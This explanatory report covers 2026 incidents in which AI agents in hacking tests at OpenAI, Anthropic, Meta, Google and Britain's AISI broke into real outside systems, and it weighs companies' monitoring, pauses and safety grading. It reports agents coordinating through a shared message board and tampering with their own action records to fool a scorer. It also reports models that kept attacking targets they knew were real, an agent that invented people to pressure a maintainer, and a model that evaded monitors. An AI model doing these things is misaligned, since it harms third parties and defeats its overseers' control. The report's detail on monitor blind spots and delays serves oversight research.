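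A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded and crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Colleagues had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders of that response didn't know about it, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

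Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the attack lasted five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, perhaps because the company was counting earlier attempts to get in. OpenAI counted roughly 17,600 actions by the attackers.

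Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, this time because agents were attacking the company's internal systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have learned that it was responsible from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

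OpenAI let outsiders investigate too. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose work on control evaluations the Future of Life Institute had credited, spent six days at the company. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages and found that 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

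*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which is the usual explanation. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without doing the tasks, and they needed to know how the scorer worked to pass those answers off as honest. They tampered with records of their own actions for the same reason. None of this could have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a model had got its answer.

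### How OpenAI's safeguards did

| Practice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Logging | OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but no monitor was reading the reasoning during the tests |
| Monitor efficacy | Security tools raised alerts about OpenAI's own network, but none about Hugging Face |
| Gated actions | OpenAI has a system that reviews agents' actions automatically, but didn't use it in these tests |
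| Circuit-breaking | Staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June |
| Third-party review | Outsiders did useful work afterwards, on about a week of events |
| Containment plan | OpenAI shut the model down, but took days to find every version |

OpenAI reported in March that its monitor missed less than 0.1% of coding traffic. The company had been monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these tests. When it later ran its current monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring, so the result may overstate how well the monitor would have done in July.

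An alert is also no use if the staff who receive it let the work continue, which was the default on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who get one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is close to what Guidelight means by circuit-breaking, but a person still has to pause the activity. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

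OpenAI took longer than it should have to complete the shutdown. It began stopping the tests soon after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main one. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running. A containment plan with an up-to-date list of every copy would have helped. Guidelight gave OpenAI a 3 for containment because it had paused work after incidents, and the company did later pause some of its training. Its response in July suggests that it is willing to stop a model, but is less reassuring about how quickly it can do so.

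The attack is weak evidence about an ordinary customer's chatbot, because OpenAI had told the models to hack and removed the safeguards that would have held them back. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when it gave them the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. But the attack is relevant to Guidelight's grades, which covered internal controls, because companies regularly remove safeguards for internal tests. The conditions of OpenAI's test also don't explain why an agent tried to get past its restrictions in May, when its assignment was to fill in a spreadsheet.

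### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic's three break-ins came from six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed after OpenAI's announcement, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Four of the six runs hit the same target.

They happened in test environments built by an outside contractor, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open. The results varied by model:

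- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

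Anthropic's logs let it find all three incidents within two days of starting to look, but some of the transcripts dated from April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact, and that third-party tests were the biggest gap in its monitoring. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

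While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its July review had missed. The set included a fourth incident, a break-in from January, which therefore came to light before METR had started its review. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. It has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks and wide access to its records and staff, far more than the three investigators had at OpenAI.

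The most useful evidence about how well monitors work comes from a later assessment, in which Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its actions may fail when that account is most misleading.

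This finding is partly why Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulated version of a hacking test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

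There was no gate between Claude and the open internet, and nothing stopped the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier works as a gate and an automatic stop for a single run, but not for a surge of misbehaviour across many agents.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, which makes its score of 0 for containment look a little harsher. The most likely reason it earned no credit is that the pause was too narrow. A lack of public evidence can't be the reason, because the company announced the stop on 30 July, well before Guidelight's cutoff.

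### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that one of Meta's models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). IT-Online reported that the model got in through another company's service and then changed internal systems. Irregular called the cause a basic configuration error, not an escape from a sandbox.

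Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Its first statement was too brief to show whether any monitor noticed the attack or how long the model continued it. The barrier around the test clearly failed, but that safeguard isn't one of Guidelight's six practices.

Irregular built the environments for Meta's test and all four of Anthropic's incidents, so these cases are weaker evidence about the industry than independent cases would be. One contractor's mistakes could explain the internet access in all of them. Those mistakes don't explain how long Anthropic took to notice, because a company that lets a contractor run its most capable models without safeguards still needs to read the records.

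Willison (2026), quoting The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Google learned in July that a Gemini model had got into real companies' systems, but said nothing publicly until the newspaper asked in September. Google's reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised the company was real. If so, the model ended the intrusions itself, and they are little evidence of whether Google's controls would have stopped it.

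Comparing companies by how many incidents they have admitted can also mislead. In August, Anthropic looked worse than Google partly because it had published its break-ins and Google hadn't. xAI made none of these disclosures, but that isn't evidence that its agents behaved any better.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute found

The fastest response of the summer came from a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its test systems on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, before investigating fully, they had ended every run and isolated the affected machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

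The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no connection with the institute or the companies, refused. This was the only clear success for a gated action in any of these incidents.

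Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. That rate, 21%, is far higher than the six runs in about 141,000 at Anthropic, but the institute had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so that going out of bounds appeared to the agent to be the only way to succeed. And the nine runs weren't independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used.

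The institute's monitoring was weaker than its response. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until a general security tool detected it three days later. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. The institute is now building one and will require a reason for giving agents internet access.

### OpenAI's autumn disclosures

More incidents from the summer became public after OpenAI's August report. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Outside researchers also found that agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared.

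That may be a fair description of what the agents did, but outsiders would still want to know about another case of the same kind because it helps to show how often a safeguard fails. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most were from May or June, before OpenAI improved its monitoring, so they are better evidence about its safeguards at that time than about its current ones.

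In May, OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, and Willison drew attention to a report on it. If OpenAI had any gate between its agents and outside systems at the time, it didn't stop the attack. None of Guidelight's six practices covers how soon a company must tell a victim.

It may also be getting harder to keep monitors effective. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has required monitors that read this reasoning in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. That rule would have covered the tests that led to the attack, but the monitors may still miss misbehaviour that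 the reasoning doesn't reveal.

### Can anyone count the incidents?

The Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks reports of misbehaving AI, counted over 300 cases in July. The count is based on users' posts on X, so it warrants a lot of caution. A user can leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour, or fake the whole exchange. People are also more likely to post about a disobedient agent when rogue agents are in the news. And most users see only the products that companies sell, while Guidelight graded what companies do internally.

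OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, a similar count that may come from the same group, reports 698 credible cases from October 2025 to March 2026, or about 116 a month. The cases came from more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X. The monthly figure had more than doubled by July, but this shows a rise in incidents only if both counts used the same method. The earlier count found cases rising faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, which suggests that publicity didn't fully explain the increase, but it ended well before the attack on Hugging Face made the news.

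METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and grades each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop it. This makes it much more useful for judging a company's controls than a raw total of incidents. Apart from two cases that companies shared anonymously, the list relies mostly on public reports. METR warns that there could be much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

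## What did OpenAI slow down in August 2026, and why?

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run, and stopped many experiments with its unreleased model Astra until it could move them to more secure systems. It explained these decisions in statements on 7 and 18 August. Other work continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

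### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's first pause came straight after the July attack on Hugging Face, weeks before the company announced a slowdown. According to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart.

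OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Models gain much of their skill as agents this way, so it is hard to build a better agent without RL.

| Work | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs with code execution or possible internet access | Stopped them after the July attack | Restarted some under new controls, changed others first |
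| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks | Resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| The largest planned RL run | Held it back | Restarted it on 28 August |
| Astra jobs that fell short of the new security rules | Paused them from 7 August | Still had many on hold on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still had them on hold on 1 September |
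| Other research and customer products | Continued | Continued |

The two-week pause was probably over before the public heard about it. The technology site TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when the slowdown started. OpenAI's later statement, *Path to Astra* (2026), places the pause after the Hugging Face incident. If the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the incident, it would have ended in the first days of August. By 18 August, the main things still on hold were the big run and the Astra jobs.

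That big run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back didn't delay the version that customers got in September. OpenAI also delayed parts of that version's development but hasn't said by how long.

OpenAI has not said what share of its training stopped. It wrote that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is plausible, but outsiders can't tell from this whether the company lost a few days of progress or several weeks.

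### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's 7 August statement was about Astra's skill at hacking. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out "critical" abilities.

The term comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which the company tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

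For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face even though it was only at the High level, so a model can break into another company without reaching the Critical level.

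The higher rating matters most for work inside OpenAI. A model rated High needs suitable security during development and safeguards against severe harm before release. A model rated Critical also needs those safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model, along with military and industrial systems.

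A stricter rule in the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for a Critical model.

OpenAI paused only the Astra work that failed its new security requirements and let the rest continue. This partial pause is consistent with the rule if those requirements amount to a Critical standard, but the framework had none to compare them with. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI had to write the requirements and judge its own compliance within a few weeks.

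*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had identified a related weakness. It argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without a standard set in advance, a company can always say its safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI deserves credit for acting early. It began pausing work on Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. Waiting for confirmation would have been easy to defend, but Astra would have run under the old controls in the meantime.

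### The new monitoring rules

OpenAI's earlier monitoring left out some training and testing in which models used tools. The new rules cover all RL training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August they have also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

In the first stage of monitoring, classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. If something looks wrong, they pass the case to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

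OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects the activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the monitoring detected it, even if everyone met their targets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over three days, an average of roughly 240 an hour. An hour's delay would have been much better than what happened in July, but a capable hacker can do a lot with 240 actions. The time limits also apply only once the monitoring notices something, so they give no protection against misbehaviour it misses.

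The coverage also has a weak point, because OpenAI has to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI underestimates another model, it could wrongly leave it unmonitored too. Monitoring every model that uses tools would avoid the problem but cost more.

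OpenAI estimates that monitoring already uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between jobs. Inference means running a model to produce output, and an RL run also needs computing power to update the model afterwards. If a run uses 1,000 chips for inference and 500 for updates, monitoring would take about 200 more, adding 13% to the whole run. Constantin's figure of "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine" is therefore a little too high for most training, and much too high for OpenAI as a whole.

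The ongoing cost of monitoring may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. It also gives managers a reason to narrow the monitoring later, particularly if a rival spends less on it.

### Other changes to training

OpenAI tightened security around its research as well. It now requires stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes, and it has separated riskier jobs from the internet so a single breach shouldn't be enough to get out. It also removed shared services that agents might exploit. In July, agents had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal service.

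The company also says it wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It is rewarding models for honesty about what they have done, and trying to remove rewards that a model can earn by cheating. These are alignment changes, so they reduce how often models do something the monitors need to catch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally, and that OpenAI at first restricted its use as a coding agent. The testing requirement is useful because it applies before the model has access to the company's code, whereas a monitor can act only once the model is running.

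### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it slowed down because of two developments, the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability, and that rapid progress in its internal research had added to the urgency. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities got ahead of safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He also told another journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment."

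Axios took Altman's post as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned, though the post doesn't clearly mean that. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Astra could be both, since OpenAI's previous models had shown poor alignment that summer.

OpenAI was less consistent about how much the attack contributed to the slowdown. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote in its own statement that it stopped the first research jobs immediately after the incident, and in the system card that it brought in strict controls to fix weaknesses the incident had revealed. The most likely explanation is that the attack caused the July pauses, and Astra's test results then led OpenAI to extend them.

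Guidelight's study can't have caused either. The slowdown was under way by 5 August, when OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Guidelight was still accepting evidence on 18 August, the day of OpenAI's second statement, and the first known reference to its published findings is from 22 August. OpenAI may have known by then that Guidelight was grading it, because the companies had a chance to correct errors. That could conceivably have affected when OpenAI published the details, but not its decision to pause work in July.

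### Was it a precedent?

OpenAI had delayed releases over safety before, most famously with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Forlini reported that this was the first time the company had paused aspects of development. The difference matters for control because a model can attack someone before it is released, as happened in July.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. According to Axios, she thinks companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, and that pacing doesn't require a delay of any fixed length.

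To use that as a guide, other companies would need to know what "enough" meant. OpenAI made the trigger for pausing fairly clear, since it had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier. Its conditions for restarting were vaguer. On 18 August it said it needed more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run, and ten days later it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It didn't publish a test that the run had to pass, so another company that copied the pause would have to come up with its own rule for ending it.

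Other companies had reasons not to copy OpenAI's slowdown. Axios noted that Anthropic had once committed to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's framework has a similar but milder provision, which allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must admit the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more careful than the rival.

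Pachocki acknowledged the problem when he announced the pause, and said it was important to build tools for coordinating this kind of pacing between companies and countries. A pause by one company shows that pausing is possible, but not that the company could sustain a pause for a year or that its competitors would join in.

### Or a late repair?

The case for this view is stronger, because much of what OpenAI announced was work it should have done before July. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier." OpenAI already had the technology to do this and was using it on most of its internal coding.

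The framework hadn't helped enough either. Constantin wrote that most of it dated from December 2023, although OpenAI had substantially revised it in April 2025. It required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". A hacking test doesn't obviously count as deployment, so OpenAI could follow that rule without monitoring the test. The August monitoring rules closed this gap for models at Sol's level or above.

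There was also some doubt about who was applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The disagreement may be only about whether moving staff elsewhere counts as disbanding a team, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had neglected the work.

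Axios reported that several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he was right, the slowdown was partly a way to keep the people who would have to fix the safeguards.

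Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, made a commercial version of the same argument: "Safety is the product." Customers won't keep paying for agents that break into other people's computers, so OpenAI had to fix them, just as a carmaker has to fix faulty brakes. This explains only part of what OpenAI did, because its customers mostly use released models, and many of the August rules apply to experiments they will never see. The commercial incentive is probably weakest in the areas where Guidelight had the most trouble getting evidence.

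The slowdown is no less worthwhile for being a repair, but OpenAI's willingness to pause after an attack is weak evidence of whether it would pause without one. The Astra decision on 7 August is better evidence because it followed a capability test, though it came only a few weeks after the attack.

### Or a response to political pressure?

On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warning that the Senate would act if they didn't. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week later, and wondered how much the letter had influenced the decision.

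Sanders's letter is unlikely to have prompted the slowdown, because he wrote it three days after OpenAI's first statement and about three weeks after the company began stopping research jobs. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to publicise what it had done, but most of the pauses described in the second statement had already started.

Pressure from the White House is harder to rule out. The Trump administration briefed selected companies on a draft of its process for reviewing powerful models in the same week that OpenAI made its first announcement. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. A company that expects the government to review its next model has a reason to look careful. But there is no evidence that officials asked for the pause, and the attack and Astra's test results are enough to explain it.

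### Astra's release

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra. This was 27 days after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

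The most relevant safety test recreated part of the July incident. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test they had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face, in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

That is a big improvement, but OpenAI's statement doesn't give the number of tests. If Astra had behaved well in 100 out of 100 tests, it could still plausibly misbehave up to 3% of the time, which is a lot for a model that will do many millions of tasks. OpenAI later amended the system card to clarify how this test related to the model's training, and to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

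According to the same documents, Astra not only revealed less in its written reasoning but could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. It was less likely than Sol overall to break security rules, so it may rarely try this in practice. Still, OpenAI had just made monitoring compulsory for the first model it considered Critical, and that monitoring relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. The classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity may help, because they don't depend on what the model writes.

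### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised on 18 August to publish a technical report on the Hugging Face incident within weeks, and did so before the end of the month. The report mattered because, as Forlini noted at the time, outsiders couldn't judge whether the new safeguards were adequate without knowing what had gone wrong.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by early December, which is the more serious omission. It has now developed and released a Critical model under a framework that doesn't specify what safeguards such a model needs. The next time a model reaches that level, readers will have only OpenAI's statements about Astra to compare it with.

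Those statements have become more detailed. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A tool like that might have found the version of the escaped model that staff overlooked in July.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models without internet access and automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research jobs, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

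The automatic stop is probably the bigger advance. Under the August rules, people could spend half an hour deciding what to do about an alert, so cutting the shutdown itself to 35 seconds would save little time in most cases. An automatic stop removes that decision, at least for the kind of escape OpenAI has already seen.

### Later calls to slow down

In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published the day Astra was released, Altman said he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace "from here on".

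Pachocki went further three days later in an essay called "An Alien Mind". Mink, summarising it for the newsletter The Rundown AI, reported that Pachocki considered alignment and monitoring still too weak for companies to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer." Pachocki called for auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that are now voluntary. But he didn't give a numerical trigger for a pause or say how long one should last. OpenAI's conditions for restarting in August also lacked both.

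NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that by 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had joined Altman in urging caution, and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. Anthropic had already called for a global pause in June, so its position on what the industry should do had changed less than OpenAI's, but it had not broadly slowed its own development.

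On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better example of a precautionary pause than OpenAI's in July. Smaller-scale research continued, as it had at OpenAI.

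Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This waiting period is the closest to what Guidelight grades, because it restricts how the company uses a model internally.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is plausible for a pause by one company, since its researchers can keep improving their methods during it and its rivals don't have to wait. OpenAI's two-week pause probably postponed those capabilities by even less. Its value depends mostly on whether the safeguards OpenAI built during those weeks work better than the ones that failed in July.

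## Does the study show that companies cannot control their AI?

Not by itself. A reader could take any of three claims from Guidelight's scores:

- The companies have not published evidence that they fully control their AI systems.
- The companies do not fully control them.
- The companies could not fully control them even if they tried.

The low scores establish the claim about publication. They also give some support to the claim that companies lack full control, but the summer's break-ins are much stronger evidence of that. The scores don't support the claim that companies couldn't achieve control, and Guidelight itself thinks companies could build stronger controls with the tools they already have.

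### From unpublished to missing

Because Guidelight counted only public evidence, a 0 can mean that a company has no safeguard or that it hasn't disclosed one. The Future of Life Institute faced the same problem in July 2025, when it entered "None found" for xAI's internal safeguards. xAI may have had safeguards that the institute couldn't see. Experts also disagree about how to interpret a lack of public evidence. In the institute's 2026 index, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

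The argument that a silent company probably lacks the safeguard goes like this:

1. A company with a good safeguard gains by showing it.
2. The company had a chance to show it.
3. It could have done so safely.
4. It didn't.
5. So it probably doesn't have the safeguard.

The strength of this inference depends on how often a company with the safeguard would publish evidence of it. Suppose a company without the safeguard publishes nothing, and a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to have the safeguard or lack it.

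| Chance that a company with the safeguard would publish evidence | Chance that a silent company lacks it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% |

If companies rarely publish what they have, silence tells the reader almost nothing.

Companies seem to care what graders think of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He has an interest in believing this, though, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey.

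But publishing can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside tests related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. Its rivals may do the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism because they didn't disclose what they do.

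Companies also have a legal reason to avoid precise commitments. California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for these companies, but their lawyers will still prefer "we may restrict the model" to "we will restrict the model within an hour".

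The companies had a chance to publish. Guidelight let them add evidence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released long safety documents in the last few days before its deadline. The Future of Life Institute had also surveyed them, with three questions on internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all replied, yet none got above a D+ in the part of the index that covers internal monitoring and control. The survey was a good opportunity to describe any strong safeguards they hadn't yet made public. A company with a security reason for silence might still have held back, though, because the institute publishes the replies.

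Security is the best reason for companies to withhold details of their controls. Knowing what a monitor looks for and how many warnings it takes to stop an agent would help a hacker and might help a misbehaving model. Models learn from public text, so a detailed description of this year's monitor could end up in the training data of next year's model. But an attacker gains very little from learning that a containment plan exists, which role is responsible for it or when staff last rehearsed it.

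Companies can also let auditors look at the sensitive parts, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a practical path to justified trust. So even when secrecy explains why the public hasn't seen a safeguard, an outsider could still have checked it.

In the few cases where the public later learned more, companies had sometimes been silent about work they were doing and sometimes about a gap in their monitoring. OpenAI's coding monitor was already running before the March post, so a grader working in February could easily have missed it, and Google says it measures catch rates that it hasn't released. But OpenAI had also been silent about its hacking tests, where no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the 90% row of the table seems to overestimate how much companies disclose.

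The strength of this inference also varies by practice. A company that had paid for an outside review and passed would almost certainly announce it, so a 0 for third-party review probably means there was no review worth mentioning. A company is less likely to publish a list of gated actions, which is more sensitive and less interesting to the public, so a low score there is weaker evidence that the company has no gates.

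Public evidence can also overstate a company's control, because companies don't always do what they have published. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, and they found that most policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. Seven of the twelve policies they studied got 0% for involving internal auditors, so it is unclear who would notice if staff ignored the policy.

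Scoring companies on public evidence is still defensible, as long as readers don't treat the score as a measurement of control. The obvious alternative, giving companies credit for safeguards that only they can see, would reward whichever company made the boldest private claims.

### What the companies admit

The claim that companies lack full control doesn't have to rest on silence, because the companies have admitted a good deal.

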